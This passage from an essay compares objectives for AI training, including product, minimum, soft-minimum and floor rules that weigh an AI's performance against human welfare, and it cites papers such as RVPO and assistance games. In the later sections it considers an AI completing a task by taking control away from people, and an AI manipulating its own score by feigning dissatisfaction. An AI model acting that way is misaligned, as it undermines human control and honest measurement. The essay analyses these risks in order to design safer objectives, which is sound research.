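A further principle can fix the weights among people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This implies that everyone counts equally on a common scale. The principle seems hard to apply to a benchmark score and a person's well-being, because they have no common levels to swap.

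The economist Amartya Sen objected instead that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with nothing have a total of 3.16. Adding utilities favours the equal split, although total well-being is the same in both cases.

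If utility is instead the logarithm of well-being, adding utilities ranks outcomes that are certain by the *product* of people's well-being. Harsanyi's theorem is then compatible with multiplying, if the logarithm describes how people should take risks with their well-being. Greaves regards much of Sen's dispute with Harsanyi as verbal, because "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory gave it one. But a developer has to measure H on some scale, and whether to add or multiply depends partly on which one.

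### When the two sides disagree about the facts

Harsanyi also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when people use different probabilities.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Based on their own beliefs, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from an even split.

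A robot that always maximizes the same weighted sum can't carry out this plan. The colour doesn't change how much either of them enjoys cake, so the robot has no reason to favour Alice when the colour is red. Critch proves that any such robot gives at least one of them less than 27.

The solution is to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot observed. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, compared with 20 for an even split. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, so Harsanyi's fixed weights would have been enough.

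One could object that the bet is attractive only because somebody is badly wrong. The bet always produces a total utility of 30 and an even split always produces 40, so anyone who used the same probabilities for both people would expect less total utility from the bet. Greaves mentions a related objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people's tastes deserve deference but their beliefs about the facts do not.

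If A stands for the AI's own goals, Critch's rule has the uncomfortable consequence that the AI gains weight relative to people when it forecasts better than they do. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 60 percent to each of 20 events that then happen, and people give each one 50 percent. The AI's relative weight grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, or about 38 in all. People who knew that the AI was a better forecaster would be wise to adopt its forecasts before agreeing to the deal, and the weights would then not change. However, Critch assumes that each side already knows what the other believes and still disagrees.

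His rule is still a weighted sum, so it isn't an argument for multiplying. But multiplying Alice's and Bob's expected utilities also favours the bet, which scores 27 × 27 = 729, while the even split scores 400. If we instead multiply the utilities they actually end up with, the even split still scores 400, but the bet scores zero because one of them always goes without cake.

### Four ways to maximize a product

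When outcomes are uncertain, a developer who wants to maximize a product can maximize either the expected product, E[AH], or the product of expectations, E[A] × E[H], where E is the average over possible outcomes. The developer could also average the square root of the product, as GTAlign's reward does, or the logarithm of the product. When outcomes are certain, all four objectives rank options the same way.

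A developer faces two choices. The first is a sure (4, 4) or a coin flip between (7, 7) and (0, 0). The second is a sure (3, 3) or a coin flip between (8, 0) and (0, 8).

| What the developer maximizes | Sure (4, 4) | Flip: (7, 7) or (0, 0) | Sure (3, 3) | Flip: (8, 0) or (0, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | **8** | 7 | 6 | **8** |
| Expected product | 16 | **24.5** | **9** | 0 |
| Product of expectations | **16** | 12.25 | 9 | **16** |
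| Expected square root | **4** | 3.5 | **3** | 0 |
| Expected logarithm | **2.77** | −∞ | **2.20** | −∞ |

Maximizing the expected product favors taking the first flip, even though the flip lowers the average of both A and H and risks losing everything. When A and H both double, their product quadruples, so good outcomes have a disproportionate effect on the expected product. Someone who chose the product to protect people from ruin would therefore end up accepting an even chance of ruin for everybody.

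Taking the square root corrects this, because doubling both terms then only doubles the score. Under the expected product, the coin flip between (7, 7) and (0, 0) is as good as a sure (4.95, 4.95). Under the square root it is as good as (3.5, 3.5), and under the fourth root, (1.75, 1.75). So when outcomes are uncertain, the size of the exponents in A^a × H^b matters as well as their ratio, because it determines how much risk the developer will take with both terms at once.

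The score approaches the logarithm as the exponents shrink towards zero. In that limit, even a tiny chance of a zero makes a prospect infinitely bad, unless the developer adds a small floor to the scores.

The product of expectations gives the wrong answer on the second choice. Each side averages 4, so the flip scores 16, even though one side is certain to end up with nothing. Adding also favours this flip, and a developer who adds would be just as happy with a guaranteed (8, 0).

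Scale invariance doesn't help to choose among the four versions of the product, because they all have it.

### Tying people's fortunes to the AI's

A short formula connects the expected product with the product of expectations. Write A as its average plus a deviation a, and H as its average plus a deviation h. Then

AH = E[A]E[H] + E[A]h + E[H]a + ah

The deviations average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear when we average both sides. The average of ah is the covariance of A and H, which is positive if they tend to be high at the same time and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. This gives

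E[AH] = E[A]E[H] + Cov(A, H)

In the flip between (7, 7) and (0, 0), either both terms are 3.5 above their averages or both are 3.5 below, so the covariance is 12.25. Adding the product of the averages, also 12.25, gives an expected product of 24.5. In the flip between (8, 0) and (0, 8), the product of the averages is 16 and the covariance is −16, so the expected product is 0.

A system trained to maximize the expected product therefore has an incentive to make human welfare rise and fall with its own performance. This could be good if A stands for the AI's own goals, because an AI that prospers only when people do may be safer than one that does best when they do badly.

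But the incentive also discourages backups. Imagine an AI that runs a hospital's schedule and has an even chance of scoring 9 or 1 on A. If the hospital keeps a manual backup, human welfare is 5 either way, and the expected product is 25. Without the backup, welfare is 7 when the AI does well and 1 when it does badly. Average welfare falls from 5 to 4, but the expected product rises to (63 + 1)/2 = 32. A developer maximising the expected product would therefore remove the backup, because welfare adds less to the product when A is low, which is when people need the backup.

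Taking the square root of the product makes this bias much weaker. The expected value is 4.472 with the manual backup and 4.469 without it, so the developer would keep the backup, but only by a small margin. If removing the backup left average welfare at 5, with 9 in the good case and 1 in the bad one, the expected square root would rise to 5 and the developer would remove it. The logarithm doesn't have this bias, because the average of ln A + ln H is the average of ln A plus the average of ln H, whether or not A and H are high or low in the same cases. The same is true of the expected sum.

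### The dispute over independence

If A and H are the parties' own utilities, Harsanyi's theorem implies that every version of the product must break one of his premises. The expected product, the expected square root and the expected logarithm all break ex ante Pareto. In the second choice, both parties expect 4 from the flip and 3 from the sure outcome, so both would choose the flip, but a developer who maximizes any of these three scores would overrule them. Some philosophers think that overruling them can be right. They accept the Pareto principle for outcomes but not for gambles, since we may know that somebody will lose badly even if we don't know who.

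The product of expectations satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates the independence axiom, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Under independence, if one prospect is better than another, mixing both with the same chance of a third prospect doesn't change which is better. A sure (3, 3) has a product of 9, and a sure (8, 0) has a product of 0. Giving each a 50% chance of being replaced by (0, 8) changes the averages to (1.5, 5.5) and (4, 4), with products of 8.25 and 16, so the order reverses.

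Supporters of the product of expectations, who call their approach geometric rationality, accept this and defend it as fair. Their example is a couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Suppose Atlanta would give Alice a utility of 4 and Bob 1, and Boston would give Alice 2 and Bob 3. Boston has the higher product, 6 to 4. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, which would give Alice 2 and Bob 10. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. With Atlanta as the fallback, they are 2.4 and 8.2, for a product of 19.7. The couple therefore chooses Atlanta, which supporters consider fair because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants.

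The usual objection is that someone could exploit this couple. If they began with the Boston plan, they would pay a small fee to change it to Atlanta. If the job then fell through, they would compare the two cities again, find Boston has the higher product, and pay another fee to change back. Defenders reply that the couple shouldn't compare the cities again, because Bob agreed to a fair plan and losing the 80 percent gamble doesn't entitle him to a new one. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that giving up independence doesn't lead to irrationality or exploitation.

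Economists had made a similar case against Harsanyi long before. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected that independence rules out preferring a fair lottery to giving a good outright to one of two people with equal claims. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) allows for this preference by replacing Harsanyi's weighted sum with a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The product of two people's expected utilities is also quadratic.

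A defender of independence can answer that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. Living in Boston after breaking a promise to Alice is a different outcome from living in Boston without having made one, and if we score them separately, the apparent violation may disappear. This saves the axiom, but the scores for A and H must then reflect each outcome's history as well as its end state.

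Fairness can justify a coin flip only if both parties can have a fair chance at something. When A is a task score, it can't have such a chance, so a good average for A does not make up for leaving people with nothing half the time. If A instead stands for an AI's real interests, people would still have to trust the AI to honour the plan even when it loses.

### Scoring each episode or the average

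Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a system learns from several kinds of reward at once, face the same ambiguity and distinguish two criteria. For the "expected scalarised return", the developer combines the rewards from each episode into one score and then averages the scores. For the "scalarised expected return", the developer averages each kind of reward over all episodes and then combines the averages. If the developer combines rewards by multiplying, the first criterion is the expected product and the second is the product of expectations. The two criteria are equal if the developer adds the rewards instead, which is one practical advantage of adding.

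*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the first criterion with a treatment plan that weighs the chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients, so the plan should do well in each case. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), which considers the whole CES family, recommends combining the averages when a system runs many times and its rewards accumulate.

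For an AI assistant, the choice depends on whether the same person has all the conversations. Suppose the assistant scores (8, 0) in half its conversations and (0, 8) in the other half. If one person has all of them, and the benefits of the good ones last, an average of (4, 4) may describe that person's situation well enough. If a different person has each conversation, the average hides that half of them got nothing. GTAlign's reward avoids this problem by scoring each reply separately.

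However, scoring whole episodes with a product makes learning harder. Suppose A and H start at 0, and the system can add 1 to either of them at each of two steps. The highest possible product is 1, which requires raising each term once. If the system can't take its first choice into account when making the second, always raising the same term gives 0, and choosing at random gives an average of ½. With a sum, every sequence scores 2, so the system doesn't need to remember its first choice.

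In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) prove that even approximately maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, including in problems simple enough to write out as a table. They also give a learning method that lets the system's choices depend on the rewards it has collected so far, which achieved higher Nash welfare in their experiments than methods that maximize a weighted sum. Developers can still use product objectives, but they can't expect standard methods to find the best policy.

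### Side payments

Another argument for adding applies when the two sides can pay each other. The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing a pile of tokens. The discussion below the post uses 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. Maximizing the product of their gains gives each of them 50 tokens, so Alice gets 50 cents, Bob gets $500 million, and the other half of the potential $1 billion is lost.

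Alice and Bob could do much better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice $500 million. Bob would be almost exactly as well off as under the equal split, and Alice would be a billion times better off. Maximizing the product misses this because scale invariance discards information about who gains more. A cent to Alice counts the same as $10 million to Bob, since each is a hundredth of the most that person could get.

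The post argues that the list of options was incomplete, not that Nash's rule is wrong. If Alice and Bob can pay each other, they can divide the billion dollars however they like, and the product is highest when each gets $500 million. Maximizing the product then means maximizing the total and splitting it equally.

The same reasoning weakens the case for giving people half of the electricity when an AI is 1,000 times as productive as they are. If the AI's output could be transferred to people one for one, it would be better to give the AI all the electricity and split the 1,000 points equally, raising H from 0.5 to 500. People might well prefer a share of the AI's output to a share of the electricity.

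This argument requires something that both sides value and can transfer. It fits well when A is the operator's benefit, because an operator can share profits with users through refunds or lower prices. An operator can't transfer benchmark points to users. Where money isn't available, the post suggests trading influence over future decisions, which is roughly what Alice and Bob do in Critch's example.

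The payment also has to happen. A developer who only maximizes the sum would give Bob all the tokens and Alice nothing, and an AI that already controlled the electricity might have little reason to share its output. Commenters on the post also questioned the equal split. If the tokens were worth $10 million each to Alice as well, she would still get $500 million, so her share doesn't depend on what she could have done with them. The post's author replied that neither of them gets anything without the other's agreement, so their positions are equal.

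## The case for protecting the lower term

The zero veto protects human welfare only from falling to exactly zero. Suppose one assistant scores 10 on performance and 1 on human welfare, and another scores 1,000 and 0.01. Both have a product of 10, so a developer who multiplies the scores has no reason to prefer the first, and would choose the second if its performance were slightly higher. A large enough gain in performance can make up for any loss of human welfare that leaves it above zero.

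Multiplying lets a gain in one term offset a loss in the other, which people who think the worse-off side should come first consider its main flaw. They would maximize the smaller of the two terms, or use a softer rule that still limits this offsetting.

### Rawls and Kalai

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He argues that they would allow inequalities of income and wealth only if these benefit the worst-off group, because they can't estimate their chances of ending up in any position, they care little about gains beyond a decent guaranteed minimum, and under other principles they might end up with a life they couldn't accept.

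Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to defend adding up people's welfare, but he gave people an equal chance of being anyone. He objected that someone who always guarded against the worst case would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

Rawls's argument applies more naturally to the people whose welfare H measures than to A and H themselves. The argument depends on imagining that we could be any of the parties, which we can do with an assistant's users but not with a benchmark score.

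The economist Ehud Kalai reached a similar rule in 1977 without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. His egalitarian solution is the best feasible outcome in which both sides gain equally over the disagreement point. It gives up scale invariance but meets a stronger monotonicity condition than the one he had proposed with Smorodinsky. Under this condition, neither side ends up with less when new options are added and none are removed.

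To prove this, suppose the largest equal gain available is 5 each, and either side can always discard some of its gains. If the only options were outcomes in which neither side gains more than 5, swapping the sides would leave the set of options unchanged, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (5, 5). By monotonicity, adding back the other options can't leave either side with less than 5. If any further gain for one side would reduce the other's gain, (5, 5) is the only outcome left.

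Monotonicity is attractive for AI because AI systems keep improving. In the earlier example, a better training method left users worse off under the product objective. Under Kalai's rule, the same method would raise both scores from 7.5 to about 7.7.

Kalai also showed that bargaining in stages doesn't change the outcome under his rule. If the two sides settle on (7.5, 7.5) and treat it as the disagreement point when the new method arrives, they still end up at (7.7, 7.7). Under Nash's rule, they would reach about (7.9, 7.6) if they bargained in these same stages, but (10, 7) if they waited for the new method before bargaining.

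### How much a gain in A can buy

A developer can limit how much a high term compensates for a low one without using the minimum as the score. The harmonic mean, 2AH/(A + H), is the member of the CES family with ρ = −1. It is 1.82 for (10, 1) and 0.02 for (1000, 0.01), although both assistants have the same product.

As A grows indefinitely, the harmonic mean approaches 2H but never reaches it. Starting from (10, 1), H has to stay above 0.91 to keep the score at 1.82, so no improvement in performance can make up for losing more than about 9 percent of human welfare. A series of small trades can't get around this limit, because each one would have to keep the score at 1.82 or higher.

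The same is true for every negative exponent ρ. Starting from (A, H), the lower limit is (A^ρ + H^ρ)^(1/ρ), and human welfare has to stay above it no matter how high the AI's performance goes.

| Exponent ρ | Limit on H, starting from (10, 1) | Starting from (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (product) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| −0.5 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 0.995 | 3.5 |
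| Minus infinity (minimum) | 1 | 5 |

A negative exponent alone is not enough to protect the lower term. With an exponent of −0.1, a sufficiently large gain in A could still make up for losing 99.7 percent of human welfare. The limit on how far H can fall is also much looser when the two terms start out equal. From (5, 5), the harmonic mean would allow H to fall by almost half.

Supporters of the product have a good reply when the feasible set is convex and neither score can be negative. Maximizing the product then gives people at least half of the highest welfare they could have had. On the scale used in Nash's proof, the highest product is at (1, 1) and no feasible sum is above 2, so H is 1 at that point and can't be above 2 elsewhere. For example, a developer who could mix the assistants at (10, 1) and (1000, 0.01) equally would get averages of 505 and 0.505. Their product is about 255,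 compared with 10 for either assistant alone.

So the objection applies mainly when a developer can't mix options, or when training scores each reply separately. It also depends on A being able to grow enormously. If A is a test score with a maximum of 100, it can rise only tenfold from 10, so under the product it can't make up for more than a tenfold fall in H. Profit and the output of an AI pursuing its own goals have no such ceiling.

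### Soft maximin in small worlds

In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers published tests of a rule they called soft maximin. Their agents transformed each objective's score x with a function that counts losses much more heavily than gains, then added the results. The version that did best in their tests uses ln(x + 1) for positive scores and 1 − e^(−x) for zero and negative scores. A score of 3 is worth 1.4, and a score of −3 is worth −19.1. An agent would need a score of about 194 million on one objective to make up for a −3 on another.

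Despite its name, this rule is close to a product when A and H are both positive, because adding ln(A + 1) and ln(H + 1) ranks outcomes in the same order as (A + 1)(H + 1). It differs from A × H mainly in that a zero in one term doesn't make the whole score zero, and in that it penalizes negative scores harshly.

The researchers tested it on simple agents that learned by trial and error in small grid worlds. In one, an agent carried bottles along a corridor. It earned 25 points for each delivery and lost a point for each step, and a separate safety score fell when it dropped a bottle. A third score, which the agent never saw, subtracted 50 points for each bottle left broken on the floor. The main comparison was with an agent that pursued deliveries only after its safety score reached a hard threshold.

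By the end of training, the two agents did equally well in three of four worlds, but the soft agent did worse in the fourth, a box-pushing puzzle. The soft agent made fewer serious mistakes while learning to carry the breakable bottles. The threshold agent sometimes stalled for about 2,000 episodes, apparently because every way of finishing the task carried too much risk of breaking something. The researchers had also expected the soft agent to cope better when they multiplied or divided the safety scores by 10 or 100, but it beat the threshold agent in only 5 of 16 such tests and lost in 2.

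Another test compared the soft rule with an older rule that scores everything as −e^(−x), which puts a ceiling on the value of any gain. The agents had to keep up their supplies of food and drink, and could also collect gold. When gold was 16 times as valuable, the soft agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the agent with the ceiling. Beyond a certain point, the agent with the ceiling visited the gold less often as the gold's value rose. An agent that added its scores tended to pursue one resource and neglect the others.

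These were tiny worlds, and the results are weak evidence about modern language models. One of the researchers, Roland Pihlakas, has since tested two such models with Kuriakose, though both models were old by 2026. *BioBlue* (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini divide 10 units between two goals at each of 100 steps. The reward for each goal was the logarithm of its running total, with a penalty for imbalance, so the best strategy was to keep the totals about equal. In one run, Claude divided the units sensibly at first, then gave everything to one goal from the eleventh step on. The final totals were 1,076 and 154, and their product is less than half what an even split would have given.

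Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may have caused this habit by adding rewards during training. They did not test that explanation or train a model on a concave reward to see whether it would help.

### RVPO

More direct evidence comes from language models trained with a soft minimum. *RVPO*, by Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) at Apple, starts from a common training method in which a model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores each one on several criteria. GDPO, an existing version of this method, converts each criterion's scores into standard scores, which measure how far an answer is above or below the group's average. It then averages each answer's standard scores across the criteria, so a very good score on style can offset a very bad one on safety.

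RVPO replaces this average with

−(1/k) × ln((1/M) × Σ e^(−kZ))

where Z is the standard score on each of M criteria and k controls how much weight the low scores get. When k is close to zero, the result is close to the average, and as k grows it approaches the minimum. Take an answer with standard scores of 2 and −2. Its average is 0, the same as for an answer that scores 0 on both. RVPO gives it −1.3 at k = 1 and −1.7 at k = 2.

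Compensation is limited here too. With two criteria, an answer's overall score can exceed its lower standard score by at most ln(2)/k, which is about 0.69 at k = 1. With 17 criteria the limit is ln(17)/k, or about 2.8 at the same k, so one bad score is easier to outweigh when there are many others.

Montero and colleagues also place their method in the CES family. If we replace each Z with e^Z, which is always positive, GDPO's average corresponds to the product, and RVPO corresponds to an exponent of −k. Comparing GDPO with RVPO therefore compares a product with something closer to the minimum, though the product is of transformed scores, not of A and H themselves.

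The main experiment used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, trained on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each. The models were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and each training run was repeated five times. The table gives the average of the runs' best scores and the average of their final scores.

| How training combined the criteria | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
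|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

The soft minimum beat the average at every size, and its biggest advantage was that models degraded much less late in training. The evidence that it beats the other methods is weaker. At 14B, its best score was about 0.01 above the hard minimum's, which is less than the variation between runs. At 7B, asking the judge for a single overall score worked slightly better by the end of training.

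The results also depend heavily on k. In single runs at 7B, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, but raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0. Montero and colleagues chose the better schedule using the same benchmark they report. When they applied priority weights to the standard scores before averaging them, a single run of GDPO finished at 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204. A developer who knows which criteria matter most may do just as well by averaging weighted scores.

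A second experiment, in which models learned to call software tools, is closer to the case of A and H because it had only two rewards, one for making the right call and one for formatting it correctly. Models trained with RVPO learned the format faster, but their final accuracy was almost the same as with GDPO. Both methods averaged 71.9 percent with the smaller model. With the larger one, RVPO averaged 80.4 percent and GDPO averaged 80.7 percent.

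None of these criteria compared human welfare with the AI's performance. The experiments are encouraging because they show that a soft minimum can stop a model from neglecting part of a task, but they don't show that it would protect people.

### Which term is lower?

A developer has to know which term is lower before protecting it. The minimum depends on the unit of H, as the earlier example showed, and also on where zero is set. If every H rises by 6 because the welfare survey now starts from a lower zero, the smaller of each assistant's two scores becomes 7 for X, 6 for Y and 4.5 for Z. The developer then ships X, the assistant that is worst for users, instead of Z.

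A supporter can reply that using the minimum only requires us to judge which side is worse off, not by how much. Squaring both scores, or taking the logarithm of both, never changes which option has the highest minimum. Judging who is worse off is often possible between two people, since a healthy person with a good job is plainly better off than someone who is ill and destitute. It is much harder to compare a person's welfare with a score on a coding benchmark. A developer could decide that 5 means "just acceptable" on both scales, but that amounts to choosing an exchange rate.

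Standard scores avoid this choice, but they compare each answer with the model's other answers, so "low" means low for this model. If every answer in a group harms the user equally, each gets a standard score of 0 for harm, and RVPO treats them all as average.

Measurement errors are a further problem, because the lowest score may be the least reliable one. Montero and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion. That criterion received about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight under the hard minimum, compared with 1.2 times under RVPO. The noise had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, but errors in a survey of human welfare could be less random and more harmful.

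### The side that is hardest to please

An AI could be the hard-to-please utility monster that dominates the minimum. In the earlier electricity example, equalizing the two scores gave 91 percent of the supply to an AI that was a tenth as productive as people. If A measures how well an AI's own goals are met, and those goals are very hard to satisfy, a rule meant to protect the weaker side could protect the AI at people's expense. An AI that could influence its own score would also have a reason to appear dissatisfied.

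One could avoid this by taking the minimum only over people. The researchers Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a similar objective, which favours the people with the least power and leaves out the AI term. But this gives up the idea that A and H deserve the same protection.

Another common complaint is that the minimum ignores improvements to the higher term. It scores (3, 3) and (3, 8) equally, although moving from the first to the second would help people without lowering the other term. Stastny and colleagues break such ties by considering only Pareto-optimal outcomes, but the minimum would still rank (5, 5) above (4.9, 100). The harmonic mean ranks (4.9, 100) higher, scoring it 9.3 against 5 for (5, 5). This is a strong reason to prefer a soft minimum, though anyone who chooses one must also choose how soft to make it.

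### Floors and strict priorities

A developer who mainly wants to rule out terrible outcomes for people could set a floor instead. For example, the developer could require an H of at least 4 and then choose the option with the highest A. Among X, Y and Z, that gives Y. A floor of 1 would give X, and a floor of 4.5 would give Z. This method doesn't need a common scale for A and H, because the developer compares H only with a level on H's own scale. It also protects only H, however dissatisfied the AI may be.

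Floors also have drawbacks. Once H reaches 4, the floor gives no reason to raise it to 9. A floor's meaning is also unclear when outcomes are uncertain. If H must never fall below it, almost any useful action may be too risky, which is roughly how the threshold agent got stuck with its bottles. If only the average H has to stay above the floor, some people can fall far below it.

A strict priority ordering goes further and compares options on H first, using A only to break ties. Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. But when H is measured finely, exact ties almost never occur, so A would hardly ever matter. A developer would probably have to combine the ordering with a floor, or treat small differences in H as ties.

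In November 2025, Albergotti reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability in its AI models (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). In September 2026, the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

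People in control can make bad decisions, so human control is not the same as human welfare. A code of conduct is also not a training objective, and Microsoft has not yet trained models on this one. Still, the rule about failing tasks shows a weakness in both the product and the minimum. Let H measure how well people remain in control, and write each outcome as (performance, H). Suppose a model can either fail its task and leave people fully in control, which scores (0, 10), or complete the task by taking control away, which scores (10, 0). Both outcomes have a product of 0, a minimum of 0 and a sum of 10. A developer using any of these rules with equal weights therefore has no reason to prefer the safe failure, but any floor on H above zero rules out taking control away.

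## The case for giving the AI no term of its own

Multiplying the AI's performance (A) by human welfare (H) gives the same score, 0, to failing a task safely (A = 0, H = 10) and to completing it by taking control away from people (A = 10, H = 0). If the developer leaves A out of the objective, the safe failure scores 10 and taking control scores 0.

People who favour this approach think that a system built to serve people should have only people's interests in its objective. Good task performance already raises H when it helps people, and it's hard to see why a developer should reward performance that helps nobody.

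They also point out that the zero veto is symmetric, so when A is zero, the product is zero whether people are thriving or miserable. The effect is arguably worse when A is slightly above zero. Suppose A stands for the AI's own goals, and an outcome scores 0.01 on A and 10 on human welfare. Raising A to 0.02 while cutting human welfare to 5.1 raises the product from 0.1 to 0.102, even though people lose nearly half their welfare and the AI gains only a hundredth of a point. The same symmetry gives the AI half the electricity in the earlier example.

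A smaller exponent on A would help by reducing A's influence on the objective. With A^0.1 × H, doubling A makes up for a fall of only about 7 percent in H. But with any exponent above zero, the objective is still zero when A = 0, however high H is. Only an exponent of zero avoids this, and the objective is then just H.

### Assistance games

The best-known proposal of this kind is the assistance game, defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In this game, a human and a robot share one payoff, the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. A robot can learn that someone wants coffee by watching her in the morning, but it shouldn't start to want coffee itself. Its objective is always her reward, and knowing that she wants coffee helps it pursue that.

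The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it watches the human act.

In one example, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and its output counts only for what it is worth to her. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would give her 1.02 points, and making one of each would give her 1. But if she made two staples, a robot that expects her to make whatever she likes best would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would then make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 points to her. If she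 makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 points. She therefore does better to give up 0.02 points to teach the robot what she wants.

Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to someone and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average. Proposing the plan and letting her veto it is worth 6, if she always knows which case she is in. If she doesn't, asking is still better as long as she is right more than 60 percent of the time. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by asking.

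Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows θ, θ never changes, and both sides start from the same probabilities. They also compute the best pair of strategies as if someone could program the human as well as the robot, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) allows for humans who don't act rationally, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective and both sides know the starting probabilities.

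The main criticism is that there may be no true θ to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured against each other. If he is right, a person may have no utility function at all, but assistance games allow only for uncertainty about which one she has. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise notes that the original model gives each person a single utility scale, on which any two outcomes can be compared.

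I find this criticism hard to answer, but it doesn't favour multiplying, because A × H also needs a single number for human welfare.

### Measuring power instead of preferences

To avoid the problem, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that would try to keep people able to get whatever they might turn out to want, without asking what that is. The idea comes from Sen's capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

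Capability is first defined for one person and one possible goal, such as being in the garden. It is 1 if she has already reached the goal and 0 if she can't reach it. Otherwise it is the chance that she would reach the goal if she tried, multiplied by a discount factor for each step it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that takes two steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time has a capability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. The chance comes from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes.

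The next step combines the capabilities, C, for all of a person's possible goals into one number, her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ (zeta), the exponent on each capability, to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose among eight goals and be sure of reaching any of them has a power of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, offers four goals at a capability of ½ each and is worth log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

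To combine the power of different people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ (xi) is a positive number. Since 2^I is a person's effective number of options, this adds up the options raised to the *negative* power −ξ. For a fixed population, it ranks outcomes in the same way as the CES formula with ρ = −ξ, so it limits how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

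The table compares this score, at ξ = 1, with adding and multiplying two people's options.

| Alice's and Bob's options | Sum | Product | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 1,024 | 1,025 | 1,024 | −0.001 |
| 2 and 512 | 514 | 1,024 | 0.99 |
| 32 and 32 | 64 | 1,024 | 4 |

Adding people's option counts favours giving Bob 1,024 options and Alice only one, which leaves her no choice, over giving them 32 each. Multiplying the counts ranks these two outcomes equally. P ranks the first below an outcome in which they have only two options each.

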